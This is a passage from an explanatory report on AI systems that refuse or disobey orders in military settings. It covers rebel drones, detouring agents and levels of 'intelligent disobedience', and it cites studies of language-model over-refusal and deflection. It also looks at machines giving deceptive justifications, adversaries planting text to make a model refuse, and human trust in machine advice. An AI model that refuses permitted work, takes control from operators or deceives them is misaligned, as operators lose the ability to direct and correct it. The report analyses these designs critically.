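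The framework classifies a wide range of possible designs. A drone that declines to strike is a rebel agent, and so is a drone that tries to change what another drone or a person is doing. Coman and Aha also discuss a machine's ability to produce narratives that justify its rebellion "either sincerely or deceptively". In a weapon, deceptive narratives would defeat the purpose of giving reasons, since an operator needs true reasons to decide whether the machine or the order is mistaken.

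*The Ideal Rebellion* (Boggs, Dannenhauer, Aha and colleagues, 2018) describes a rebel agent built in simulation. Operators send drones to spray herbicide on invasive plants. The spray kills everything within one square of the drone, and the drones have instructions to protect endangered plants. A drone that detects an endangered plant near its target tells the operator why it objects and suggests other targets if it can find any. The operator can accept an alternative or insist on the original target. If the operator insists, the drone decides whether to comply or refuse.

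The researchers varied how often the operator insisted on an order and how often the drone then complied. When the operator insisted more often, the drone killed more invasive plants and more endangered ones. An operator who always insisted raised the share of each kind killed by about 60 percentage points compared with one who never did. Varying how often the drone complied changed that share by only about 20 points, because it mattered only after an operator had insisted. When the scoring gave both kinds of plant equal weight, the drone's refusals made no difference to the overall result. They improved it when endangered plants counted double and worsened it when invasive plants did.

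This result reflects priorities more than good judgment. Both the operator's insistence and the drone's final answer were decided by weighted random draws, so neither depended on how many endangered plants were at risk. A stubborn drone moved the outcome towards the goal its designers had given it. The drone also marked any goal it had finally refused, so that it would automatically rebel against that goal in future. A military version would need a way to reconsider a refusal, for instance after a scout has confirmed that the vehicle is a tank.

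Boggs and colleagues contrast their drone with an earlier small humanoid robot by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, which refused to walk off a ledge until a person promised to catch it. Overriding a refusal by supplying a missing fact is quicker than finding a second officer with a code, but a false promise works just as well unless the robot can check it.

### Disobedience by detour

A machine can also follow its rules by carrying out an order in an unexpected way. In *R-HTN*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) gave simulated drones a set of directives, each a true-or-false test such as whether the drone is inside a hazard zone. Before each move, the program checks the drone's current position and the next one. If either breaks a directive, one version of the drone stops and waits for a new command. Another version takes the permitted step that brings it closest to its destination and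 continues from there. The work was partly a response to human inattention in earlier experiments, where people controlling several drones at once often failed to reroute them when the airspace ahead became restricted.

Five drones flew across a grid of 20 by 20 squares with ten hazard zones that either stayed in place or jumped around at random. Over 100 runs at each setting, drones that ignored the directives reached an average of two to three of their five destinations and broke the directives four to six times per run. Drones that disobeyed by stopping reached two to two and a half destinations on average, while those that disobeyed by detouring reached four to four and a half. Neither of these two kinds ever broke a directive.

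The simulation's design favored disobedience. Each drone started with 38 points of energy. An ordinary step used one point, and a step into, out of or between hazard squares used 20. An obedient drone that entered a zone and left therefore ran out of energy, so the directive nearly always served the user's goal. In a war, however, a commander may knowingly accept the loss of a drone to reach an important target. The perfect record on violations is also unsurprising, since the drones always knew where the zones were and no zone could appear on top of them. When two directives conflict, the program picks one arbitrarily.

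The user can give the stopped drone a new command but cannot order either version to enter the zone. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues leave adding that ability to future work. This limit may be tolerable when the hazard is weather, but in a weapon it would remove the positive override.

### Levels of intelligent disobedience

The term "intelligent disobedience" comes from guide dog training. If a blind handler tells the dog to go forward and a car is coming, the dog stays put. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) extends the idea to machines and describes what disobedience could look like at six levels of autonomy.

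| Level | What the machine does by itself | How it could disobey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Runs a fixed routine | It cannot, though a misread instruction may look like disobedience |
| 1 | Supports a person's actions | Offers a correction that the person can reject |
| 2 | Handles well-defined subtasks | Ignores an unsafe instruction |
| 3 | Works alone in some conditions and can hand over to a person | Takes control from the person for a limited time |
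| 4 | Works alone within constraints, subject to human override | Breaks a constraint, such as a speed limit during a medical emergency |
| 5 | Works alone in all conditions | Rejects its mission |

The guide dog that refuses to cross is at level 2, which corresponds to a machine refusing an order. Arkin's governor is also at level 2, because it blocks orders that would violate its constraints. When the dog pulls its handler around an obstacle, it briefly takes charge, which is level 3. A weapon at level 3 that took control from an operator trying to stop it would be resisting an override. At level 4, a machine disobeys by breaking its constraints, which for a weapon include the boundaries of the area where it may attack.

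Mirsky also describes a five-step procedure from earlier work with the computer scientist Peter Stone. For the drone, it would work roughly like this. The drone has a standing goal, such as sparing civilians, and receives an immediate one, to strike the vehicle under the trees. It infers the commander's plan, perhaps to stop enemy armor from reaching a bridge. It then checks whether the plan fits both goals. If the vehicle looks like a tractor, the drone tries to resolve the conflict by asking for clarification, proposing a different target on the same road or, as a last resort, refusing.

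The third step separates this model from Arkin's. Arkin's governor checks a proposed attack against its rules and doesn't need information about the commander's goal. A machine that infers the commander's plan can object earlier and suggest something useful, but it can also infer the wrong plan and object to a sound order. Mirsky presents a research agenda rather than a working system.

The guide dog is an imperfect model for a weapon. It protects the person giving the order, and it can see a car that its handler cannot. A drone's operator often sees the same video as the drone, and the people at risk are strangers on the ground. An enemy may also try to trick a weapon, which people don't usually do to a guide dog. According to Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, Mirsky requires a disobedient machine to explain itself, have defensible grounds, and let the user override its disobedience. Arkin's design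 meets the last requirement in principle, while the herbicide drone explains its objection but can still ignore the operator's answer.

### Language models that decline in words

Mirsky counts OpenAI's attempt to make ChatGPT less sycophantic as level 2 disobedience, because the model then disregards a user's implicit preference for agreement. Language models also decline requests openly. When Arkin's governor blocks an attack, an engineer can look up the rule that blocked it, but a language model's refusal usually comes from general safety training for civilian use, and there is no comparable list of rules to inspect.

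Language models vary widely in how often they refuse military questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. The highest rate of outright refusal was 98.2 percent. Softer deflections made up between 0 and 21.3 percent of replies, depending on the model. These can be more troublesome than outright refusals because a hurried officer may not notice that the reply has avoided the question.

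*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer refusals. The researchers gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US documents on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. A refusal rate of 1.7 percent was among the highest, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 almost never refused. But the researchers had removed violent content from the questions so that keywords would not trigger safety filters, and choosing between three answers is more like taking an exam than being asked to help with an operation. They also counted as a refusal any reply that did not match one of the three options, so some of the "refusals" may have been formatting errors.

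The two results are compatible because models can answer exam questions about the rules for using force and still refuse practical questions about violence, terrorism or weapons. Neither figure measures how often a model would refuse an order during an operation. One model's rate is also a poor guide to another's.

The few refusals that Johns and colleagues examined seemed to depend on wording and topic. Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B refused some questions about weapons control status, which sets how freely a unit may fire, apparently because of terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent". Qwen 3 Next 80B refused some questions about neutrality law, which the researchers attribute to political sensitivity. They based these explanations on reading the failed questions, and replacing the suspect words and asking again would be a stronger test.

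For a machine that is supposed to object to bad orders, wrong answers may matter more than refusals. The best models answered 95.4 percent of the questions correctly and the worst 81.1 percent. Even strong models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees, where a sound objection would be most valuable. One question describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians for a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the expected harm is not excessive in relation to the advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model that treats any attack that kills civilians as unlawful would object to lawful orders, while one that treats incidental deaths as always acceptable would fail to object when it should. Most of the models tested were small or older, so newer ones may well do better.

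A model's refusals are separate from its supplier's usage limits, which restrict what a customer may do with the model. The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concerned usage limits. A model may refuse a task that the limits allow because a word in the request resembles something it learned to avoid, or carry out a task that they forbid because nothing in the request reveals the task's purpose. A commander therefore could not predict the model's behavior from an agreement on usage limits.

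Some developers publish rules that let a model object to a task but forbid resistance, in the sense of undermining human oversight. These rules describe how the developer intends the model to behave, and only testing can show how far it conforms to them.

### False refusals and enemy deception

Any machine that can refuse bad orders will sometimes refuse good ones by mistake. In a design like Arkin's, these mistakes become more common as rules are added, because one wrongly applied prohibition is enough to block an attack. Suppose the governor checks 20 prohibitions, and poor sensor data makes each of them apply wrongly in 1 percent of lawful attacks. If these errors are independent, the governor will block about 18 percent of lawful attacks. Reducing the error rate to 0.1 percent per rule lowers this to about 2 percent. Adding rules makes the machine more cautious, but it also makes a refusal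 weaker evidence that an attack is unlawful.

Johns and colleagues argue that even rare refusals can do damage because they tend to occur when the stakes are high, such as when someone asks when a unit may engage. The concern is reasonable for a model that an officer consults under fire, but the harm depends on what people can do after the refusal. An officer who gets no answer about the rules of engagement can ask a lawyer if there is time, while a crew whose interceptor refuses to fire may have only seconds to respond.

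The designs above offer several remedies. A machine can object and leave the decision to the operator, or let a person lift the refusal. It can look for another way to do the task, as the detouring drones did, or a person can supply a fact it lacks. All of these take time, and the two-person override takes the longest. For a weapon that defends against incoming missiles, it may be better to settle the rules beforehand and give the machine no power to refuse a launch.

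Enemy deception is a harder problem. If enemies know that a drone will not attack near a cemetery, they can gather in cemeteries. If they know that it spares ambulances, they can paint a red crescent on a truck full of ammunition. Drones with directives about hazard zones might be vulnerable to false reports of such zones. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues arranged their grid so that hazards could never completely surround a drone, and specified that a drone with no permitted route left should stop. An enemy able to insert false zones into the drone's map could therefore stop it. An enemy might also plant text that makes a language model refuse a task, by putting it in documents the model is likely to be asked to summarize.

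An enemy can also exploit the rules that human soldiers follow, as the funeral case shows, but it can exploit software more reliably. A trick that works on one drone will probably work on every drone with the same program, and the enemy can repeat it until someone changes the rules, whereas a human crew may become suspicious after the second ambulance.

Operators still need strong evidence before overruling such refusals. At the earlier ten-to-one cost ratio, an operator needs to be about 91 percent sure that the machine is wrong before insisting on a strike. Even if enemy fighters were using half of all the vehicles with ambulance markings, the markings alone would leave the operator only 50 percent sure, and the refusal should stand. The operator needs evidence about the particular vehicle, such as a report that soldiers have just loaded shells into it. The calculation leaves out one cost,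 which is that an enemy who succeeds with a false ambulance is likely to use more of them.

Keeping the exact triggers secret would make deception harder, but operators need to know them to judge whether a refusal makes sense. Designers could instead require evidence from a second source before a refusal takes effect. An enemy would then have to deceive both sources, but a real ambulance that only one source had recognized would lose its protection.

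## Experiments and surveys on military trust in machine advice

An operator's overrides help only if the operator doubts the machine more often when it is wrong than when it is right. The rates in the earlier example, 80 percent and 10 percent, were assumptions. Researchers have tried to measure the real rates by asking people to identify a target, showing them advice that is sometimes false, and letting them answer again. Most participants were civilians or students, the few from the military were cadets, and nobody was in danger.

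### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a task that polling firms gave in 2022 to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of military aircraft and used the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail to decide whether each plane belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They first practiced on five pictures with no time limit and immediate feedback. They then identified ten more with a limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In the five harder pictures, one of the three features was completely hidden.

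After most answers, a supposed team member offered an opinion. The survey described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or "still undergoing testing". People could then keep their answer or change it. In about one round in nine, people received no advice and their first answer stood.

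A random draw decided whether the advice was right, so the labels were unrelated to its accuracy. An adviser labeled "tested" was wrong about half the time, as often as one labeled as still in testing.

People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was right at random, it contradicted about half of all first answers, however good those answers were, so people gave way in at most about 46 percent of disagreements. The testing label had little effect. Other things being equal, people were 1.7 percentage points more likely to change an answer for a tested algorithm than for one still in testing, while a harder picture raised the likelihood by 3.5 points. A tested human analyst persuaded people most often. When the adviser was still in testing, the algorithm persuaded them more often than the analyst did, perhaps because people expect a half-trained program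 to make fewer mistakes than a half-trained person.

Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on how much people already knew about AI. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index and estimated how often people at each level would change an answer after receiving an algorithm's advice. The estimated rate was 20 percent for those with the least background, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. They relate this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. In their interpretation, people who know nothing about AI avoid it, a little knowledge leads people to rely on it too much, and those who know the most rely on it about as much as they should.

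The curve alone doesn't show that. Half of the advice was right, so a changed answer was often an improvement, and a switching rate of 20 percent is not clearly more "averse" than one of 16 percent. The results for people who did badly during practice are better evidence. As their AI background increased, the share of their changes that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. Few people were at the top of the scale, though, with only 25 of 9,016 respondents getting both quiz questions about AI entirely right.

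The task was also very hard for the public. On average, people got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can barely do a task loses little by taking advice, and people seemed to take their own skill into account. Those who got every practice picture wrong changed their answer after an algorithm's advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score. Trained aircraft spotters might behave quite differently from both groups.

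### The same test at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn had defended testing the public partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do the identification task differently. A repeat of the experiment at the United States Military Academy gives some reason to expect a difference. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 took the test in May 2025 for a tiny amount of course credit. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

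The test for automation bias used only the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, in which people could check the advice against the visible features. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and civilians in 9.0 percent. These figures appear to be shares of all the rounds, including those in which the algorithm was right, so they understate the risk. In a second analysis, restricted to rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

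The table sets out the counts. The rows marked "about" assume that the algorithm was wrong half the time.

| Easier rounds with advice from an algorithm | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds with wrong advice | about 258 | about 796 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of wrong-advice rounds | about 8% | about 18% |
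| Counted as algorithm aversion | 229 | 718 |
| Share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Share of right-advice rounds | about 89% | about 90% |

Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion, which they define as rejecting correct advice, was equally common in the two groups, at about 45 percent, and far more common than automation bias. This is hard to accept, because their counts would mean that participants rejected the algorithm's advice in nearly every round in which it was right.

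A person can reject correct advice only after a wrong first answer, since otherwise the advice agrees with them. Even if the cadets had guessed at random, only about 129 of their 258 rounds with correct advice would have begun with a wrong answer. They had scored 77 percent in practice, and at that rate about 59 would have. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but their totals match the number of all easier rounds with an algorithm's advice. The 229 cases therefore very probably include many cadets who answered correctly, received matching advice and sensibly kept their answer.

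If so, the experiment provides no evidence that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms, or that aversion is the more common problem. If practice scores carried over to the timed rounds, the cadets would have corrected a wrong first answer about half of the times the algorithm's advice made that possible (29 of 59). The civilians, with a practice score of 52 percent, would have done so about a fifth of the times (78 of 382). This estimate is rough because the timed pictures were harder than the practice ones, but it shows how two groups could treat good advice very differently and still both have a figure near 45 percent.

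The gap in automation bias is probably wider for the same reason. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and cadets gave more right first answers.

The testing label mattered more to cadets than to civilians. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was labelled as tested and in 4.6 percent when it was labelled as still in testing. For civilians the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made almost no difference to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust, but the label was uninformative, so cadets who gave it weight were relying on a false signal. The result does suggest that cadets listen to claims about testing, which is useful if the tests resembled the battlefield but risky if a supplier has exaggerated them.

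These switching rates come from the paper's text, which gives overall averages of 6.5 percent for cadets and 11.6 percent for civilians. Its descriptive tables give 14 and 23 percent, about twice as high. A different denominator could explain the gap, but the paper doesn't reconcile the figures. The true rates are therefore uncertain, but by either measure cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as civilians.

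Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's military and AI education may explain why the cadets did better, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is some evidence against AI knowledge as the explanation. The cadets were also much better at identifying the aircraft, more of them were men (72 percent, against 43 percent of the civilians), and they took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. The statistical adjustment covers practice scores and sex, but cannot separate the effect of being a cadet from that of taking the test in 2025. The result also depends on only 20 cases in which a cadet followed wrong advice.

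Both versions of the experiment measured only commission errors. When the system gave no advice, people could not revise their answer, so the researchers could not observe whether the lack of advice led anyone to miss an enemy aircraft.

### Decisions to fire

People deferred to a machine much more in a simulation of drone strikes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images for about two thirds of a second each. A symbol on each image marked it as containing enemies or civilians. Participants then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

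The robot told participants it could make mistakes. It agreed or disagreed with their identifications at random, each half of the time, and participants never learned who had been right. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, and in 67.3 percent in the second, with 423 people online. They almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed with it.

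These reversals made participants much less accurate. In the first experiment, 72.1 percent of initial identifications were correct, but only 53.8 percent were correct after the robot disagreed. In the second, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is worse than guessing. Decisions about the missile followed the same pattern. Participants who had first seen civilians were less willing to change their minds than those who had first seen enemies, so the robot talked people out of strikes more easily than into them.

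Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. The evidence was no longer on the screen, they were only about 55 percent confident in their memory of it, and a machine might well remember a symbol better than a person. In the online experiment, they rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Someone who is right 72 percent of the time will make fewer errors by following an independent adviser who is right 85 percent of the time. The participants' mistake was misjudging the robot's ability, and they had no way to correct that during the simulation.

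This also helps to explain why people deferred to the advice more often here than in the aircraft test, where participants could compare it with at least some evidence in the picture. An operator who can replay the drone's video is in a similar position to participants in the aircraft test, while one who glimpsed a vehicle before it drove behind a building is more like Holbrook's participants. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task did not resemble the military's real procedures and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise.

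The robot's appearance hardly mattered. A life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than one on a screen. Online, participants reversed 67.9 percent of the identifications that a talking humanoid contradicted, compared with 65.1 percent when the robot was a plain machine that only displayed text.

A machine can also advise people about what to value. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months in a simulated command center, 41 with a small robot as their assistant and 21 with a person. The cadets then faced a war dilemma with five options. Sparing every civilian would result in about six million deaths in all, and sparing every soldier would result in about four million. The cadets chose once, read their assistant's written advice to minimize total deaths, and chose again.

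Just under half changed their answer, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a person. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimize civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again, with 16 returning to their original answer. The similar rates suggest that after three months with the cadets, a robot had about as much influence as a human colleague, although groups this small could hide a moderate difference. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answer just because they thought again. Because the dilemma had no correct answer, Tossell and colleagues could measure how easily advice moves people but not how often it misleads them.

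### Choosing a missile

Some machine advice to the military is about which weapon to use rather than which target to strike. The US Navy designed the Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile so that operators could redirect it in flight, and planned for strikes of up to 128 missiles. When a new target appears, someone has to decide which missile to divert. Cummings and Guerlain studied how much of this decision to give to a computer in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*.

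The researchers divided the choice of missile into steps. A computer can quickly rule out missiles that lack the fuel to reach the target or carry the wrong warhead. Choosing the best of the remaining missiles is harder, because the operator may have information that the program lacks, such as an intelligence forecast that another target will soon appear nearby. A recommendation at this point could lead the operator to skip the reasoning that would have brought the forecast to mind.

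Sixty-four engineering students tested computer recommendations for missile retargeting on paper, after about an hour and a half of training and a qualifying quiz. One version of the test used a printed matrix of data about the missiles, and the other added icons marking the computer's suggestions. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that the recommendations could cause automation bias and that more automation did not necessarily improve performance. The design for the Tactical Tomahawk therefore automated the retargeting decision as little as possible.

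Results from students using a printed sheet are weak evidence about naval officers with live missiles. Still, independent information is valuable, so it makes sense for the computer to do the filtering, where the operator has little to add, and for the operator to weigh what only the operator knows. This takes more time, and if missiles are about to run out of fuel, a fairly good recommendation may be better than a careful choice that comes too late.

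### How reliability affects checking

Experiments suggest that operators check a reliable machine less, which can save them time and effort. In one experiment, described in *Automation*, people without a decision aid responded correctly to 83.68 percent of events. People with an aid that was right 88 percent of the time responded correctly to 88.67 percent, hardly better than the aid would have done alone. The study also found that having an aid caused omission errors, in which people missed events that they might have noticed without it.

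People sometimes hesitate when a machine is wrong but still make the mistake. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, volunteers worked with an aid that was right 80 percent of the time. On the trials where it was wrong, they were slower and less accurate. Performance fell by different amounts in two groups with different variants of a gene, an early sign that averages hide large differences between people. This result is far from enough to justify selecting operators by genotype.

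A short run of good advice can lead people to trust a machine too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. An operator whose new targeting software performs perfectly in its first week may likewise accept its mistakes in the second.

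The finding most often applied to accurate military systems comes from a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera. Kahn and colleagues report that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low, and infer that higher accuracy increases automation bias. The comparison does not show that higher accuracy alone was the cause, because the systems also differed in how much their accuracy varied. Users have more reason to check a system when its accuracy regularly drops. *Check the box!* describes earlier work that fits this explanation, in which users who had encountered errors during training checked more afterwards.

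The effect of workload is less settled. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, users are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending. However, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found in an experiment that neither interruptions nor more complex tasks changed the number of automation-bias errors, in which participants followed false alerts or missed errors that the software had not flagged. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, so the software may have prevented more mistakes than it caused.

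Operators can be right to check a machine less as it improves. The earlier example counted a missed strike as one unit of harm and a wrongful strike as five. The vigilant operator, who cancelled 80 percent of wrong strikes and 10 percent of right ones, more than doubled the harm done by a 99 percent accurate machine. If the operator instead cancels 20 percent of wrong strikes and 1 percent of right ones, the harm over 1,000 engagements is about 50 units, the same as without an operator and less than half of what the vigilant operator caused.

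If the enemy moves under the trees and the machine's accuracy drops to 60 percent, the relaxed operator lets through 320 wrongful strikes in 1,000 engagements, for about 1,606 units of harm, while the vigilant one lets through 80, for 460 units. Long experience with a good machine could therefore leave operators least prepared when overrides matter most. These numbers are illustrative, and no experiment described here measured how quickly people resume checking after a reliable system begins to fail in the field.

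### What soldiers say about AI

Lushenko and Sparrow surveyed US military cadets in 2024 about AI and future war. In 2025 Lushenko published *AI, Trust, and the War Room*, a conjoint experiment in the US military. In a conjoint experiment, people judge hypothetical systems whose features vary at random, so researchers can tell which features raise or lower approval. Kahn and colleagues summarize the two studies as showing that some military groups trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how people should use and oversee it. These attitudes are compatible, because a person can expect a targeting program to perform well and still want an officer to approve each strike.

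The West Point study is especially useful because the same cadets answered questions about AI and acted on its advice. They were both more enthusiastic and more worried about AI than the civilians. Cadets agreed that AI is exciting by a margin of 79.5 percentage points (the share who agreed minus the share who disagreed), compared with 61.6 for civilians. They agreed that it is dangerous by 36.2 points, compared with 16.2 for civilians. Yet cadets rejected the idea that AI is sinister by 32.8 points, while civilians accepted it by 6.9. Civilians agreed, by 26.6 points, that AI is more accurate than people, while cadets disagreed by 6.9.

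When Kahn and colleagues combined all seven questions into one trust score, however, the groups had almost the same average, 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for civilians on a scale from 0 to 1. Cadets still followed the algorithm's wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did, and the score did not predict which individuals would follow it. The score mixes excitement about AI, fear of its misuse and belief in its accuracy, so it doesn't measure whether someone expects a particular aircraft identification to be right.

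More specific questions may work better. In Holbrook's experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to reverse their decisions when it disagreed. But they gave these ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot highly because they had just followed it. General attitudes can also affect which information people use. In the nine-country survey, people with above-average trust in AI followed a tested algorithm substantially more often than one still in testing, while the algorithm's testing status made less difference to distrustful people.

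Small changes in presentation might also affect how much distrust people report. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes an experiment in which a software agent helped people label targets as friendly or enemy. Distrust was highest when the agent reported what it "thinks" a label should be, and lower when it reported that it had "marked" the target and asked for consent. The researchers suggest that "thinks" may prompt people to wonder why, which the agent never explained. The agent also had different roles in the two arrangements, so the wording may not fully explain the difference.

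Even an accurate measure of an officer's trust in machine advice would be a poor predictor of how much the officer relies on it in battle. That decision also depends on the time available, access to independent information and the consequences of each mistake, and surveys don't reproduce these conditions as they would be in battle.

Fear and exhaustion might increase or decrease reliance on machine advice. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that stress makes people more inclined to treat machines as human and to trust them, but they note that their own simulation was not particularly stressful. Orders can also matter more than attitudes. Kahn and colleagues warn that some units' standard procedures might tell soldiers to accept the software's identifications unless they can prove an error. Under such procedures, skeptical and trusting soldiers would mostly do the same thing.

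## Experiments with machines that explain, object or persuade

In the aircraft test, the adviser gave only a verdict, which participants could accept or reject. A machine that also gives its reasons might show an operator what to check, or it might make bad advice more convincing. Experiments with explanations, robots that protest and chatbots that argue suggest that both happen, and that the outcome depends largely on what the person can check.

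### Showing the operator the machine's reasons

Military researchers call an interface transparent if it shows operators what the software plans to do and why. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, participants commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a preferred plan and a backup. Participants completed three blocks of eight missions, each block with a different level of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the preferred plan was wrong because of external information, such as the commander's intent. Participants could therefore be right more than 62.5 percent of the time only by overriding the agent when it was wrong.

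*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* reports two military studies of interfaces that display an agent's plan, its reasoning and the results it predicts. The researchers found that such displays could improve operators' performance and help them calibrate their trust. Trust rose as the interface showed more, but adding information about the agent's uncertainty did not raise it further. An operator who learns that an agent's output is uncertain has no reason to trust it more, so this result does not indicate a fault in the display. A designer who judged displays by trust scores alone might remove the information that helps operators decide when to override.

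Explanations are most useful when the operator has something to compare them with. If the agent explains that it chose a vehicle for its speed, an operator who knows that the commander wants a quiet approach can see the mistake. An operator who does not know the commander's intent could judge only whether the reasoning sounded sensible. Extra detail might even do harm if it confuses the operator and makes them more inclined to accept the recommendation.

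Explanations from language models can help people on average while misleading some of them. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered a question, read a model's analysis and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 percent, but every model except one also led a noticeable number of people to abandon correct answers. The worst, a small model based on Llama, had a harmful rate of 6.6 percent. Because participants were initially right less than half the time, they had more errors to correct than correct answers to lose. An analyst who is right 90 percent of the time has few errors to correct, so such analyses could easily do more harm than good.

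In another experiment, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people judged an assistant's answers less well. Participants answered questions with help from an assistant called Theta. They were right 67 percent of the time when Theta was right, but only 25 percent when it was wrong. When Theta was wrong, they were also slightly more confident and asked fewer follow-up questions. The researchers take this as a sign that people relied on Theta less when it was correct, the reverse of calibrated trust.

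Some of Theta's explanations were inconsistent. These made participants less confident but no more accurate, so people apparently noticed a problem without being able to work out the right answer. Lower confidence is little help in a quiz, but an operator can hold fire and take a second look, and lower confidence may be enough to prompt that.

Adding an explanation to a machine's recommendation can also fail to improve people's decisions. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* summarizes an experiment by researchers affiliated with Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington. Simple pass-or-reject recommendations brought evaluators' decisions closer to those of four experts, and more transparency did not improve them. This is weak evidence, because Okoone sells AI services and agreeing with experts is not quite the same as being right.

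### Robots that protest an order

A machine usually explains its advice before a person decides, but it objects after the decision, so the person has to back down to accept the objection. Briggs and Scheutz, who built the robot that refused to walk off a ledge, also studied how often people back down. They describe their first experiment in *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, published in Scientific American.

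In one experiment, a two-foot-tall humanoid robot finished building a red tower out of cans as each participant came in, and said it was proud of it. The participant then had to order the robot to knock down three towers, including the red one. In one group the robot obeyed every order, and all the participants had the red tower knocked down. In the other group the robot protested. After the first order it said it had just built the tower, and after the second that it had worked hard on it. After the third it knelt and made sobbing noises, and it complied only after the fourth. In this group, 12 of 23 people left the tower standing. Most reported some discomfort at giving the order, but their level of discomfort had little effect on whether they relented.

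Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, in *When Robots Object*, tested whether the robot's voice was responsible. They gave the same task to 42 students, half of whom heard the protests and half of whom read them on a laptop. Eight of the 21 who heard the protests spared the tower, as did 11 of the 21 who read them. Chance could easily produce that difference in groups this small. The researchers suggested, after further statistical analysis, that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant, but in their own counts fewer listeners than readers spared the tower.

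A written protest therefore seems to work about as well as a spoken one. This matters for military systems, whose objections would often appear as text on a screen. The robot's looks don't seem to matter much either. Earlier experiments by the same group had similar results with a robot that looked nothing like a person, and when the robot knocking down the tower had not built it.

Participants lost almost nothing by giving way, since they had to knock down only one tower to complete the task, although the instructions said that more would be better. The robot pleaded with them but gave no evidence that the order was a mistake, so they had no need for independent information. The experiment shows that many people will drop an unimportant order when a machine asks them to, but it doesn't test whether they can tell a sound objection from an unsound one. If a plea about a tower of cans can persuade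 about half of a robot's users to drop an order, an operator's decision to give way is little evidence of the quality of the objection.

Pressure from another person can cancel the effect. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* describes a 2007 experiment by Christoph Bartneck in which a talking, cat-like robot begged for its life while a scientist made participants switch it off. All of them eventually did, though not easily. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but a soldier carrying out a superior's order is more like Bartneck's participants than like the students with the towers.

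An objection also has to be recognizable as one. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines what happens when a language model replies to a false statement. Crowdworkers who spoke English, German or Chinese rated a statement's accuracy from 1 to 5, read a model's reply and rated the statement again. The researchers looked at replies that pushed back indirectly and replies that mixed pushback with agreement. Most forms of pushback did not reliably show readers that the statement was inaccurate.

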